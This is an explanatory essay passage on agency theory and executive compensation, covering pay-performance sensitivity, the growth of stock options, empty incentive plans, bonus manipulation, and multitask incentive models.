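A little more effort earns her *b* per unit and costs her *ce* per unit, so she raises her effort until the two are equal, at *e* = *b*/*c*.

The fixed wage only moves money between her and the shareholders, who don't mind risk in this model. The best share is the one that leaves the most for them all together, which is the value she adds minus the costs of effort and risk:

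*e* − ½*ce*² − ½*rb*²σ².

Putting *b*/*c* in place of *e* turns this into

*b*/*c* − *b*²/2*c* − ½*rb*²σ².

It is greatest where a small change in *b* makes no difference, which is where 1/*c* − *b*/*c* − *rb*σ² = 0. Solving for *b* gives

*b* = 1/(1 + *rc*σ²).

If *r* = 0.5, *c* = 1 and σ² = 2, with money measured in millions of dollars, then *rc*σ² is 1 and the best share is one half.

| Her share of the result | Value her effort adds | Cost of her effort | Cost of risk | What is left |
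|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| 25% | $250,000 | $31,000 | $31,000 | $188,000 |
| 50% | $500,000 | $125,000 | $125,000 | $250,000 |
| 75% | $750,000 | $281,000 | $281,000 | $188,000 |
| 100% | $1,000,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $0 |

Her effort rises with her share all the way to 100%, but the costs rise faster, and giving her the whole result is no better than giving her none. If she didn't mind risk, *r* would be zero and the best share would be 100%, as with the farm tenant who pays a fixed rent. The best share is smaller when she minds risk more or when luck matters more. It is larger when *c* is small, because she then responds more strongly to a given reward.

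The formula therefore supports some pay for performance, but how much depends on three numbers that no board can easily look up.

### From explanation to advice

In the 1980s economists began to test agency theory on real executives. Murphy (1999), in *Executive Compensation*, calls the executive labour market a natural laboratory for the theory and lists early studies of how pay varied with company performance and whether boards dismissed chief executives after bad results.

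McConnell and Servaes (1990), in *Additional Evidence on Equity Ownership and Corporate Value*, credit Jensen and Meckling with showing formally how the division of shares between insiders and outsiders can affect a company's value. If Dana wastes less when she owns more of her company, then companies whose managers own more of the shares should be worth more, other things being equal.

In *Management ownership and market valuation*, Morck, Shleifer and Vishny (1988) called this the convergence-of-interest hypothesis and contrasted it with the entrenchment hypothesis, which holds that a manager with a large block of votes is hard to remove and so may be freer to pursue his own interests. Jensen and Meckling's model excluded this possibility because its outside shareholders couldn't vote.

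The study used 1980 data on 371 Fortune 500 companies. It compared the share of stock that board members held with Tobin's Q, a company's market value divided by the cost of replacing its assets. Q first rose with the board's holdings and then fell.

Fabisik, Fahlenbrach and colleagues call the pattern well known and credit this paper as the first to document it. The usual interpretation is that convergence matters more at low levels of ownership and entrenchment at higher ones. That would favour giving some stock to managers who have almost none, though not as much as possible. But data from a single year can't show whether managers' ownership affects how well a company does or the reverse, since managers may also choose to hold more stock in companies that are already doing well.

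The most influential recommendation came from Jensen himself, with Kevin Murphy. In *CEO Incentives*, Jensen and Murphy (1990) reported in the *Harvard Business Review* that a chief executive's total compensation changed by only about $3 for every $1,000 change in shareholders' wealth. In an academic paper the same year, they estimated the change in the executive's wealth at $3.25. Economists call this figure the pay-performance sensitivity.

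In "Performance Pay and Top-Management Incentives", Michael Jensen and Kevin Murphy used regressions to estimate how much chief executives' pay changed when their companies' shareholders became richer or poorer. Their data covered 2,213 chief executives in the pay surveys that *Forbes* published between 1974 and 1986. For each $1,000 change in shareholder wealth, salary and bonus changed by about two cents over that year and the next. Including the effects on later salary, stock options and the chance of dismissal brought the total to 75 cents at most. Stock ownership added another $2.50, since the typical chief executive held about 0.25% of the company.

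At $3.25 per $1,000, an office like Dana's would cost a chief executive $325, compared with $60,000 for Dana. Losing a third of a cent on the dollar wouldn't deter a chief executive from getting even the needless jet in Ma and Shleifer's example.

Jensen and Murphy made three recommendations:

- Chief executives should own a substantial amount of their company's stock.
- Cash pay should bring big rewards for outstanding performance and meaningful penalties for poor performance.
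- Boards should be readier to dismiss chief executives who perform badly.

In 1976, Jensen and Meckling had assumed that people already write the best contracts they can. Jensen and Murphy argued that boards were getting these contracts wrong by paying chief executives like bureaucrats. Stulz describes the same change across Jensen's career, from explaining agency costs to pointing out where companies controlled them badly and how they could do better.

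Gindis writes that the 1976 paper's claims informed the boom in executive pay and takeovers in the 1980s. If so, the claims had still had little effect on the form of pay in the years that Jensen and Murphy studied. Jensen and Murphy also disputed that executives were earning record amounts. They argued that pay had fallen sharply after the 1930s and was only returning to its earlier level by the end of the 1980s. Option pay expanded greatly after that.

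### Was $3.25 too little?

A low pay-performance sensitivity may be right for a risk-averse executive at a very large company. If a company worth $10 billion loses a fifth of its value, its shareholders lose $2 billion. A chief executive whose wealth changes by $3.25 per $1,000 loses $6.5 million. With a 5% stake she would lose $100 million, possibly because of a recession she did not cause. Few people could afford to buy such a stake, and a board that granted one would have to give away $500 million in stock.

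The linear contract makes the argument more precise. If the company run by the executive in the table were ten times as large, with the same percentage swings in value, the swings in dollars would be ten times as large and σ² would be 100 times as large. If her effort still added the same number of dollars, *rc*σ² would rise from 1 to 100, and her best share would fall from 50% to about 1%. In a company 100 times as large, it would fall to about 0.01%.

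But her effort may also matter more in a larger company. Suppose her effort adds the same percentage to the company's value whatever its size, so it adds ten times as many dollars in a company ten times as large. The extra benefit then exactly offsets the extra risk, and her best share stays at 50%.

Both assumptions are plausible for different parts of the job. Turning down a $100,000 office saves $100,000 in a company of any size, so it makes little sense to expose an executive to a lot of risk to prevent that kind of spending. A better strategy might add 5% to a company's value, whatever its size. The case for a low sensitivity is therefore strong if the worry is perks, and much weaker if the worry is the few decisions that determine the company's future.

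Jensen and Murphy's figures fit the argument from risk in one respect. In the larger half of the companies they studied, the chief executive's wealth changed by $1.85 per $1,000, compared with $8.05 in the smaller half. But they doubted that risk could explain the low overall figure, and suggested that political pressure kept boards from offering large rewards. They also found that chief executives' pay was no more variable than that of ordinary employees, who are usually much less able to bear risk. That is good reason to think boards could have tied cash pay more closely to results. It doesn't establish how much stock an executive should own, which can't be calculated from the formula until someone can measure *r*, *c* and σ².

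### From "divergence" to "alignment"

Executive stock is now a standard example of aligning interests, but that phrase does not appear in Ross's paper, one of those that started agency theory. Ross uses the word "similarity" for the condition in which a fee schedule makes the agent and the principal rank all risks in the same way.

Jensen and Meckling don't use the word "align" either. In their introduction, they explain how a principal can "limit divergences from his interest", and "divergence" remains their usual word for the problem. They come closest when they mention pay systems that "identify the manager's interests more closely with those of the outside equity holders", which is the same idea in different words. In 1988 Morck and colleagues still named their hypothesis after the "convergence" of interests.

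Economists have since described the early papers in the newer vocabulary. In his lecture, Holmstrom says Ross asked when the two people's preferences "will be perfectly aligned". Stulz describes one part of the 1976 paper as "aligning managerial incentives with shareholder incentives". Both descriptions are accurate about the ideas, but they came 43 and 49 years after the papers, so they are not evidence of how economists talked in the 1970s.

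The idea of giving managers a stake so that they act more like owners was therefore well developed in finance before "align" became the usual word for it. It is unclear from these papers who first wrote of aligning managers' interests with shareholders', and other writers may have done so in the 1970s or 1980s.

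## How did the phrase spread through boardrooms?

Between the 1970s and the 2000s, companies changed both how they paid executives and how they explained that pay. In 1988 the aluminium company Alcoa told shareholders it was putting more of its managers' pay at risk to increase their "personal financial identification with interests of the Company's stockholders". Westphal and Zajac (1998), in *The Symbolic Management of Stockholders*, quote this statement as an example of how companies justified new pay plans in the language of agency theory. The statement closely resembles a phrase in Jensen and Meckling's 1976 paper, though neither the statement nor the paper uses the word "align". Jensen was using the word by 2005, when *CEO Pay . . . and how to fix it* (Jensen, Murphy and Wruck) referred to "aligning interests of managers and shareholders".

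### How much option pay grew

The best long-run figures come from Frydman and Saks (2010), in a paper also called *Executive Compensation*. They took the 50 largest listed US companies in 1940, 1960 and 1990, 101 in all, and collected the pay of the three highest-paid executives at each from 1936 to 2005. They valued stock options on the day of the grant with the Black-Scholes formula, a standard way to estimate what an outside investor would pay for an option. The yearly figures below, in 2000 dollars, are from the 2007 draft of their study.

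| Year | Top executives granted options | Median salary and bonus | Median total pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 46% | $0.71 million | $0.82 million |
| 1980 | 64% | $0.83 million | $1.05 million |
| 1990 | 81% | $1.09 million | $1.86 million |
| 2000 | 90% | $1.47 million | $4.62 million |

The early percentages are partly estimates, because some companies reported several years of options together. Without the estimated grants, the figure for 1970 is 26%. For chief executives, options averaged 11% of total pay in the 1970s, 19% in the 1980s and 32% in the 1990s.

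Most of the increase in the number of executives receiving options came before 1990, when Jensen and Murphy published their advice, but the grants became much larger afterwards. Among executives who received options, the median grant stayed between 20% and 30% of total pay from the mid-1950s to the mid-1990s, then reached 50% by 2000.

Jensen and colleagues give a more dramatic account: the average option grant at S&P 500 companies rose from near zero in 1970 to over $7 million in 2000. But their pay totals before 1978 leave out option grants, so the starting point is doubtful. Their figures are also averages, which a few enormous grants can pull up. Frydman and Jenter report in *CEO Compensation* that average pay for S&P 500 chief executives rose 310% between 1992 and 2001, while the median rose 213%.

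Stock options also predate agency theory. Hardly any executives received them until 1950, when Congress allowed companies to grant options that were taxed as capital gains, at a much lower rate than salaries. Within five years, more than 40% of the companies that Frydman and Saks studied had set up an option plan. Frydman and Saks also found that executives' wealth depended on company performance about as strongly in the mid-1950s as in the mid-1980s, largely because of the stock and options they already held. They therefore doubt that Jensen and Murphy's description of chief executives as paid like bureaucrats fits earlier decades.

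### Takeovers and large investors

In the 1970s, company size explained almost half of the variation in executives' salaries and bonuses, according to Jensen and colleagues. So executives could expect to earn more by expanding the company, even if the expansion lost money for shareholders. In the 1980s, outside investors began buying companies with spare cash, often against the managers' wishes, to put the money to better use.

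Some managers joined investors to buy their own companies, mostly with borrowed money. These leveraged buyouts left the managers with large stakes that they couldn't readily sell, giving boards a working example of what agency theorists were recommending. Court decisions and new laws had nearly ended hostile takeovers by the late 1980s, but interest in shareholder value continued. Shareholder activists and academics, including Jensen and Murphy, were by then calling for more pay in stock and options.

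Pension funds and other institutional investors added to the pressure. A fund with a large stake can't easily sell it when it dislikes how a company is run, so it has more reason to press for changes. Westphal and Zajac name two groups that represented such investors, the Council of Institutional Investors and the United Shareholders Association, both founded in the 1980s.

This pressure helps explain why boards wanted to link pay to the share price, but it's a weaker explanation for how much they paid. Frydman and Saks found that the rise of shareholders with large blocks of stock did not explain the growth in executive pay.

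### The $1 million tax rule

Executive pay became a political issue in January 1992, when President George H. W. Bush took a group of American executives with him to Japan to ask for trade concessions. The trip drew attention to how much more they earned than their Japanese counterparts, and presidential candidates took up the subject that year.

In 1993 Congress passed a tax rule, section 162(m), that stopped companies from deducting more than $1 million a year of a top executive's pay from their taxable profit, unless the pay depended on performance. Stock options generally counted as performance-based. If a company paid its chief executive a salary of $3 million, it could deduct only $1 million, and at a tax rate of 35% the other $2 million would cost it an extra $700,000 in tax. If it paid her a salary of $1 million and she later made $2 million from options, it could deduct all $3 million.

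Congress meant the rule to restrain pay, but Jensen and colleagues argue that many companies took $1 million to be a reasonable salary, raised cash pay to that level, and added options on top. They cite a study that found a cluster of salaries at exactly $1 million, which had not existed before the rule.

Something similar had happened in 1984, when Congress put a special tax on payouts of more than three times recent average pay to executives who lost their jobs in a takeover. Hundreds of companies that had not offered takeover payouts then introduced them, and three times average pay became the standard amount.

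New disclosure rules in 1992 also favoured options. The rules emphasized shareholders' returns and required the main pay table to show only the number of options an executive received, not their value.

The tax rule can explain only part of the growth, because four in five top executives in Frydman and Saks's sample were already receiving options in 1990. Most options also went to people whom the rule didn't cover. At S&P 500 companies, employees below the top five executives received a little under 85% of the value of all options in the mid-1990s, and over 90% by 2002. (Congress repealed the exemption for performance-based pay in 2017.)

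### Options that looked free

A company records salaries as an expense, which lowers its reported profit. Until the mid-2000s, a US company that granted an executive an option at the money usually recorded no expense, and it paid out no cash. If the executive later exercised the option, the company received the exercise price and a tax deduction.

But the option still cost the shareholders something, because the company could have sold it to an outside investor. Suppose a board grants 100,000 options when the share price is $50 and an investor would pay $15 per option. The grant costs the company $1.5 million, although its accounts show no cost. If the share price doubles and the board grants the same number the next year, the cost roughly doubles to $3 million, which the board may not notice if it counts options rather than dollars.

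Jensen and colleagues think many boards made this mistake. Between 1992 and 1998, the options that chief executives received each year rose from 0.17% to 0.27% of their companies' shares. The Dow Jones index almost tripled over the same period, so the dollar value of the grants rose by more than 300%. Jensen and colleagues could find no good reason for shareholders to want such an increase.

They have no direct evidence of what directors believed, but two other accounting changes support their view. The first was a standard that required companies to record the expected future cost of retired employees' medical benefits immediately, rather than as they paid the bills. It didn't change anyone's cash payments, yet 89% of the companies that cut these benefits did so within a year of adopting the standard. The second came in December 1998, when the body that sets US accounting standards imposed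 an expense for repricing, which means lowering the exercise price of existing options, typically after the share price has fallen. Repricing had been common until then, but it virtually disappeared after the change.

The accounting alone can't explain the timing, since at-the-money options carried no expense in the 1970s either. It would have mattered much more in the 1990s, when rising share prices made each option more expensive to grant. Once companies had to record options as an expense, many moved to restricted stock, shares that an executive forfeits by leaving too early. By 2006, restricted stock had become the most popular form of stock-based pay. Frydman and Jenter think the accounting change and the fall in the stock market in 2000 and 2001 probably both contributed to this shift, but they think the history of option pay as a whole still lacks a full explanation.

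Boards also followed only some of the theorists' recommendations. Dobbin and Jung (2010), in *The Misapplication of Mr. Michael Jensen*, point out that companies adopted stock options and more debt, which encourage risk, but not the executive shareholdings and independent boards meant to restrain it. Ordinary options also let pay depend on market-wide luck, which Holmstrom's work implied boards should try to remove. Agency theory gave boards a respectable reason to tie pay to the share price, but tax and accounting rules better explain why they used options and granted so many.

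### Plans that companies announced but didn't use

If giving a respectable reason for executive pay was valuable in itself, some companies might have given the reason without changing the pay. James Westphal and Edward Zajac investigated this in three studies of long-term incentive plans, which pay executives in shares or cash if the company meets set targets over three to six years.

Westphal and Zajac (1994), in *Substance and Symbolism in CEOs' Long-Term Incentive Plans*, followed 570 companies over two decades. Many announced a plan and then granted little or nothing under it, especially companies with powerful chief executives or poor past performance. Companies that adopted plans early were more likely to use them than those that adopted them later.

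In *Accounting for the Explanations of CEO Compensation*, Zajac and Westphal (1995) studied the reasons companies gave for their CEO pay plans, using 15 years of proxy statements, the documents companies send to shareholders before a vote. Some companies gave a human-resources explanation, that the plan would help them keep scarce talent. Others gave an agency explanation, that it would tie executives' wealth to shareholders'. Of the companies that gave any reason, more than 90% gave only one or both of these. The human-resources explanation was more common at first, but the agency explanation became the most common for plans adopted in the 1980s. Yet the plans that companies explained in agency terms were no different from the rest.

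In their 1998 study, Westphal and Zajac examined how investors responded. The study covered 408 large and medium-sized US companies, which adopted 197 new plans between 1985 and 1991. For 102 of these plans, the company had announced no grants by the end of the study. Three students read the proxy statements and found an agency explanation in 49% of them, agreeing with one another 95% of the time. Westphal and Zajac then compared each company's share returns with those of similarly risky companies on the day it mailed the statement and the day before.

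| | With an agency explanation | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Plans with grants | 2.15% (44 plans) | 1.44% (51 plans) |
| Plans without grants | 2.83% (53 plans) | 1.37% (49 plans) |

On average, a company's shares did as well after it announced an empty plan as after it announced a real one, and better when the company gave an agency explanation. Shares gained 2.83% after an empty plan with that explanation, or about $28 million for a company worth $1 billion.

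The effect of the explanation is less certain than Westphal and Zajac make it appear. For the empty plans, they report uncertainties of 0.80 and 0.89 percentage points for the two groups' averages, and they use these figures unchanged to test whether each group beat the market. But to reproduce their very strong result for the gap between the groups, one must first divide the same figures by the square root of the number of plans, which makes them about seven times smaller. Without that step, a gap this large would arise by chance about one time in five. The effect may still be real, because a separate analysis that controlled for the board's power and earlier option grants also favoured the agency explanation.

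Companies also made fewer changes to their boards after adopting empty plans. Large investors wanted companies to stop letting one person serve as both chief executive and board chair. If a company had adopted an empty plan in the previous three years, its odds of separating the two jobs in a given year were less than half those of a company without a new plan. When a second analysis split the plans by explanation, the odds after an empty plan with an agency explanation were about one-seventh those of a company without a new plan. But real plans had a similar effect, so investors may have felt less need for other reforms once they thought a company had dealt with pay.

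These studies can't establish what any board intended. Delay probably doesn't explain the empty plans, because every company that made grants did so when it adopted its plan. The link with powerful chief executives fits Westphal and Zajac's view that executives wanted to satisfy shareholders without taking on risk, but a board might also have adopted a plan in good faith and then changed its mind. Investors could see from the proxy statement that a company had made no grants yet, but not that it never would. Their reaction is evidence that they welcomed the announcement, but not that anyone set out to deceive them.

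The students were also looking for agency theory's ideas, not for a particular word, so the studies can show how the argument spread but not when "align" first appeared in proxy statements. Westphal and Zajac were using the word by 1994, when they wrote of companies pursuing "alignment between CEO and shareholder interests".

### What companies align now

Explaining executive pay has since become specialist work. Shareholders of listed US companies now vote regularly on it in advisory votes known as say on pay. Labrador's *Say on Pay* (2025), a guide for companies preparing their proxy statements, has a section on using the summary to "Tell Your Compensation Story". The law firm Wachtell Lipton's guide to required disclosures covers the "pay versus performance" rules, under which a company reports its executives' pay alongside its shareholders' returns.

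A May 2026 course outline, *The Top Compensation Consultants Speak*, has the heading "Aligning and Disclosing Pay and Performance". It refers to aligning two numbers rather than two people's interests. In a rising market, the numbers can move together without the executive doing anything differently. A company can report both numbers in a table, but it can't directly observe whether an executive's decisions serve the shareholders.

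At an AI company, alignment also refers to how the product behaves. In October 2026 the AI developer Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which a US company needs before it can sell shares to the public. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, complains that the filing mostly treats alignment issues "as prosaic". The complaint is about the risk that AI systems will behave in ways people don't want, not about executive pay.

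The filing's cover also describes an approach to control that differs from stock pay. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must "balance" stockholders' financial interests against the interests of others the company affects and its stated public purpose. A trust will generally choose a majority of the directors, and its trustees are supposed to be "financially disinterested". Agency theorists wanted the people in charge to have a larger financial stake in the share price, whereas Anthropic wants these trustees to have none. Mowshowitz concludes, however, that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

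## Why did executives game their bonuses?

Besides shares and options, most executives receive an annual bonus that depends on a number such as profit or sales. *The Effect of Bonus Schemes on Accounting Decisions* (Healy, 1984) cites a 1980 survey in which 90% of the thousand largest US manufacturers paid managers bonuses based on reported profit. Managers can affect these numbers more directly than they can affect the share price, which makes the numbers useful for motivating people but also easier to manipulate.

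The classic article on this problem came from management research rather than economics. *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B* (Kerr, 1995) updates an essay first published in 1975. Kerr starts by observing that people find out which activities are rewarded and then do them, or at least pretend to, often neglecting everything else.

One of his examples is an orphanage, which exists to place children in good homes. If its budget, its staff and its director's prestige all grow with the number of children living there, the director has a reason to make adoption difficult. He also compares American soldiers in two wars. In the Second World War, they could expect to go home once their side had won. In Vietnam, they went home after a fixed tour of duty, whether or not the war was going well, so a soldier who wanted to get home had more reason to avoid danger than to win. In both examples,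 people can be rewarded for something other than what the organization wants without falsifying anything.

### A bonus with a floor and a cap

In 1990, Jensen argued for bigger rewards for good performance. Jensen (2003), in *Paying People to Lie*, attacks the most common way of providing them. Under a typical plan, a manager gets no bonus until the result reaches about 80% of the budget, when the bonus jumps to a substantial amount. It then rises with the result up to a cap at about 120% of the budget.

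Suppose Maria runs a division with a profit budget of $10 million. She gets no bonus below $8 million. At $8 million she gets $40,000, and each further $1 million of profit adds $15,000, up to a maximum of $100,000 at $12 million. Meeting the budget exactly pays $70,000.

Maria can also move profit from one year to another. She can bring sales forward by offering customers a discount, or push profit back by delaying deliveries and paying next year's bills early. Suppose moving profit in either direction wastes $200,000, and next year's profit will be $10 million if she doesn't move any.

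| Where she stands this year | Profit this year and next if she does nothing | Profit this year and next if she moves some | Change in her two bonuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Far below the floor | $6.0m, $10.0m | $5.0m, $10.8m | +$12,000 |
| Just below the floor | $7.5m, $10.0m | $8.0m, $9.3m | +$29,500 |
| Just above the floor | $8.5m, $10.0m | $9.0m, $9.3m | −$3,000 |
| Just below the cap | $11.5m, $10.0m | $12.0m, $9.3m | −$3,000 |
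| Above the cap | $13.0m, $10.0m | $12.0m, $10.8m | +$12,000 |

If profit is just below the floor, the executive brings some forward to get the $40,000. If the floor is out of reach, she has no bonus to lose this year, so she reports even less profit and saves the rest to earn her something next year. Accountants call this taking a bath. Between the floor and the cap, wasting $200,000 costs her $3,000 in bonuses, so she leaves profit where it is. Above the $12 million cap, more profit this year would earn her nothing, so she saves the excess for next year and has no reason to look for more.

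Jensen describes managers at a heavy equipment maker who shipped unfinished machines from England to the Netherlands to record the sales in time for their bonuses. They then finished assembling the machines in a warehouse near the customer, at great expense. He also watched the managers of another manufacturer do what Maria does in the first two rows of the table, one after the other. In September they announced that prices would rise by 10% on 2 January, which gave customers a reason to order early. When they saw in November that they would miss their bonuses anyway, they announced the largest quarterly loss in the company's history.

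Managers also try to influence the budget itself. Suppose Maria expects to make a $12 million profit next year. If she persuades her boss that $10 million is realistic, she will earn the maximum bonus of $100,000. If she tells the truth and he sets the budget at $12 million, she will only just meet it and earn $70,000. Her boss may guess that she is understating what she can do and demand more, so neither of them gives an honest forecast. The rest of the company plans around these forecasts. Jensen describes a sales manager at a beverage company who predicted low demand so that he could easily beat his forecast. The operations staff believed him, and his region ran out of the company's main product during a holiday season.

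This opportunity was common. In a sample of 177 large US companies that Jensen and colleagues cite, 89% judged performance against a budget or the previous year's result, both of which managers can influence.

### Why Jensen wanted a straight line

Jensen proposed keeping budgets for planning but removing them from pay. Maria might get $7,000 for every $1 million of profit, starting from the first dollar with no upper limit. She would still get $70,000 for making $10 million. But wasting $200,000 to move profit would now cost her $1,400 in every row of the table, and she would get $84,000 for making $12 million, whatever budget she had agreed to.

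The line has to be straight because a curve gives managers another reason to manipulate their results. In Jensen's example, a plan pays $10,000 at 80% of the budget, $12,000 at 100% and $20,000 at 120%. A manager who meets the budget every year averages $12,000. One who alternates between 80% and 120% averages $15,000, even though the company does no better. If the curve flattens out instead, managers gain by making their results look steadier than they are.

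Later theory supports him in a related case. In *Optimal Contracts with a Risk-Taking Agent*, Barron, Georgiadis and Swinkels (2018) analysed an agent who can gamble with the result at no cost. They proved that if the agent doesn't mind risk and the principal can't make the agent pay for losses, the principal profits most when pay rises in a straight line with the result.

How much companies would gain is much less clear. Jensen suggests that productivity could rise by 50% to 100% where such problems exist, but his main evidence is one machine shop, which the sociologist Donald Roy described in 1952 after working there for almost a year. Jensen also notes evidence that people will game a goal for the satisfaction of reaching it, even when no money depends on it. He concedes that a straight-line bonus doesn't stop anyone from exaggerating. Maria would still earn $7,000 for inventing $1 million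 of profit, so the company would still need good auditors and penalties for cheating.

### What company accounts show

Healy had already looked for this behaviour in company accounts. He collected the bonus plans of 94 large US industrial companies and compared the plans' floors and caps with the companies' results across 1,527 company-years between 1930 and 1980.

Healy's evidence comes from accruals, the difference between a company's reported profit and the cash its operations bring in. A sale on credit, for example, adds to profit before the customer pays. Many accruals are unavoidable, but managers have discretion over some of them. They can choose how quickly to write off a machine's cost, or delay a delivery until after year-end. Healy predicted that accruals would tend to raise profit when it was between the floor and the cap, and lower it when it was outside that range.

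The clearest pattern was in inventories, where changes raised profit in 80% of the company-years between the floor and the cap, compared with 69% of those above the cap and 59% of those below the floor. Total accruals fit the prediction well for plans with both a floor and a cap. For plans with only a floor, accruals lowered profit about equally often above and below the floor, although they were lower on average below it.

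Healy points out a flaw in these comparisons. Suppose a company writes off stock that really has become worthless. The write-off is a negative accrual, and it may also push profit below the floor. Low accruals would then coincide with missed bonuses even if no manager had manipulated anything.

Healy had a better comparison for the cap, because he could use companies with similar cash flows but no cap. He sorted the company-years above a cap into ten groups by cash flow and compared each group with those companies. In nine of the ten groups, accruals were lower at the companies with a cap. When he repeated the test for companies that had a cap but hadn't reached it, their accruals were higher in nine of the ten groups. A result at least as lopsided as either of these would occur by chance about one time in a hundred.

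The test does not cover the floor, and later researchers disagreed with Healy about it. Holthausen, Larcker and Sloan (1995) used confidential bonus data in *Annual bonus schemes and the manipulation of earnings* and also found managers holding profit down at the cap. But they found no sign of it below the floor, and concluded that Healy's method had probably produced his result there.

*Reexamining and Refining Bonus-Induced Earnings Management*, a recent draft by Ma and Olson (2026), uses a different method, based on tax rates, and reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. In the third quarter, a US company has to report its best estimate of its tax rate for the whole year. Changing that rate in the fourth quarter is one of the last ways to alter the year's profit. Ma and Olson recalculated each company's profit using the third-quarter rate to estimate what it would have been without a late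 change.

In one study, companies below the floor of the chief executive's bonus plan tended to raise their tax expense, which made profit look worse. The study found no evidence that companies above the cap were saving profit for later. Companies in the range where a little more profit would help tended to lower their tax expense, but almost entirely under plans where the bonus jumps at the floor. Most of these reductions came from companies that would otherwise have missed the floor, and the reductions dropped sharply once companies had reached it. The sample is small because it includes only plans based on after-tax profit.

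The evidence is therefore mixed on whether managers hide profit when they can't earn more from it this year. There is stronger evidence that they adjust their results to reach a goal that pays. *Compensation goals and firm performance* (2016) reports that many more companies narrowly beat the goals in their executives' pay plans than narrowly miss them, especially when the goal is for profit. Honest effort could partly explain this, since a manager who is close to a goal may work harder to reach it. But revising a tax estimate doesn't increase sales, so honest effort is a poor explanation for what Ma and Olson found.

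### Paying for part of a job

A bonus that rises in a straight line with a measure of performance also fails when that measure leaves out something important. Jensen and colleagues describe how the retailer Sears paid mechanics in its car-repair shops a commission on the profit from repairs that customers authorized. Mechanics misled customers into paying for repairs they didn't need, and Sears abolished the commission in 1992 after California officials threatened to close its repair business in the state.

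In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), Holmstrom and Milgrom begin their analysis of such jobs with a dispute about schools. Supporters of tying teachers' pay to students' test scores expected teachers to work harder. Critics expected teachers to drop whatever the tests didn't cover, such as curiosity, creative thinking, and speaking and writing well. In earlier models, the agent had only one task, so those models could represent only the supporters' side.

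Holmstrom and Milgrom also drop the assumption that people dislike all work. Suppose a teacher is happy to work 40 hours a week without a bonus and doesn't mind how she divides her time between teaching the tested skills and teaching creative thinking. Her students need both, and neither is any use without the other, so let the value of her week be the hours she spends on one multiplied by the hours she spends on the other.

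On a fixed salary, a teacher is willing to split her time however the school asks. If she splits 40 hours evenly between tested skills and other skills, the value of her week is 20 × 20 = 400. If the school adds a bonus for test scores, she may work 50 hours, but she earns more for each hour she spends on tested skills, so she spends all 50 on them. The value of her week falls to 50 × 0 = 0.

Holmstrom and Milgrom proved this kind of result for a home renovation, where the owner can measure whether the builder finishes on time but not how much care he takes. If the job is worthless without care, the best contract is a fixed fee with no bonus for finishing on time, even if the builder doesn't mind risk. In the earlier model, an executive who didn't mind risk should have received 100% of the result.

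The conclusion depends on the two tasks competing for the same time and attention. If teaching basic skills well makes it easier to teach creative thinking, the case for rewarding test scores is stronger. Most jobs lie between these extremes, and for them the best bonus in the model is weaker, but not zero.

The model also implies solutions other than changing the bonus. An employer can inspect quality, as many factories that pay by the piece do. It can also give one person the tasks that are easy to measure and another the rest, and pay a strong bonus only to the first.

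Ownership can help too. In fast-food chains at the time, franchisees, who run their own restaurants under the chain's brand, kept at least 90% of their sales revenue after royalties. Managers of company-owned restaurants typically got no explicit bonus, although the work was almost the same. Holmstrom and Milgrom argue that this is because a franchisee who neglects the restaurant bears the loss in its value. A hired manager with a strong bonus for this year's sales could leave that loss to the company.

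### How strong a bonus should a bad measure carry?

In 1992, George Baker, an economist at Harvard Business School, showed that the best bonus depends on how closely the performance measure follows what the principal wants.

Suppose a manager can do two things, in amounts *a* = (*a*₁, *a*₂). Her work is worth *f*·*a* = *f*₁*a*₁ + *f*₂*a*₂ to the company. The company can't observe that value, only a measure *g*·*a* = *g*₁*a*₁ + *g*₂*a*₂, so it pays her a salary plus a share *b* of the measure. Her effort costs her the equivalent of |*a*|²/2 in pay, where |*a*|² = *a*₁² + *a*₂².

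A small increase in the first action earns her *bg*₁ per unit and costs her *a*₁ per unit, so she increases it until *a*₁ = *bg*₁. Likewise, she chooses *a*₂ = *bg*₂. Her choices depend on *g*, which determines her pay, and not on *f*, which the company cares about.

The surplus, which she and the company can divide between them through her salary, is the true value of her actions minus the cost of her effort:

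*f*·*a* − |*a*|²/2 = *b*(*f*·*g*) − *b*²|*g*|²/2.

This is greatest where a small change in *b* makes no difference, so *f*·*g* − *b*|*g*|² = 0, and

*b* = *f*·*g*/|*g*|².

Suppose the first action is real work and the second is inflating the accounts. Real work adds one unit to both the company's value and the measure. Inflating the accounts adds two units to the measure but nothing to the company's value, so *f* = (1, 0) and *g* = (1, 2). Then *f*·*g* = 1 and |*g*|² = 1 + 4 = 5, so the best bonus rate is 1/5, or 0.2. If one unit is $1 million, the results are as follows.

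| Bonus rate | Increase in the measure | Increase in true value | Cost of her effort | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| 20% | $1.0m | $0.2m | $0.1m | $0.1m |
| 40% | $2.0m | $0.4m | $0.4m | $0 |
| 100% | $5.0m | $1.0m | $2.5m | −$1.5m |

If the company could pay for true value directly, the best rate would be 100%. The executive would do only real work, adding $1 million at a cost to her of $0.5 million, for a surplus of $0.5 million. With the flawed measure, the surplus is at most $0.1 million, a fifth as much.

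Even under the best contract, the executive puts twice as much effort into inflating the accounts as into real work. The company may know this and still prefer to pay the bonus, because without it she would do no real work. A board that looks only at the measure will think stronger bonuses always work better, because the measure keeps rising while the surplus falls.

The low rate comes entirely from the difference between *f* and *g*. It isn't there to protect the manager from bad luck, since nothing in this example is random and she doesn't mind risk. Better measurement would make a stronger bonus worthwhile. If better auditing halved the effect of inflating the accounts, *g* would become (1, 1), the best rate would rise to 50%, and the surplus would rise to $0.25 million.

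### Stock pay and false accounts

Paying executives in stock doesn't avoid the problem, because investors judge a company partly by its reported profit. Executives who exaggerate profit may push up the share price and sell their shares before investors find out.

In 2006, the economists Daniel Bergstresser and Thomas Philippon reported that companies manipulated their profits more when their chief executives' pay was more sensitive to the share price. In years when accruals made up a large part of reported profit, chief executives also exercised options and sold shares in unusually large numbers.

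The same year, Natasha Burns and Simi Kedia studied large US companies that had to correct their published accounts. They found that misreporting was more likely when a chief executive's options were more sensitive to the share price. They found no such link for shares, or for salary and bonus. Their explanation was that options, unlike shares, limit what an executive loses if the fraud comes to light and the share price collapses. (Some companies also manipulated the options themselves, by backdating them.)

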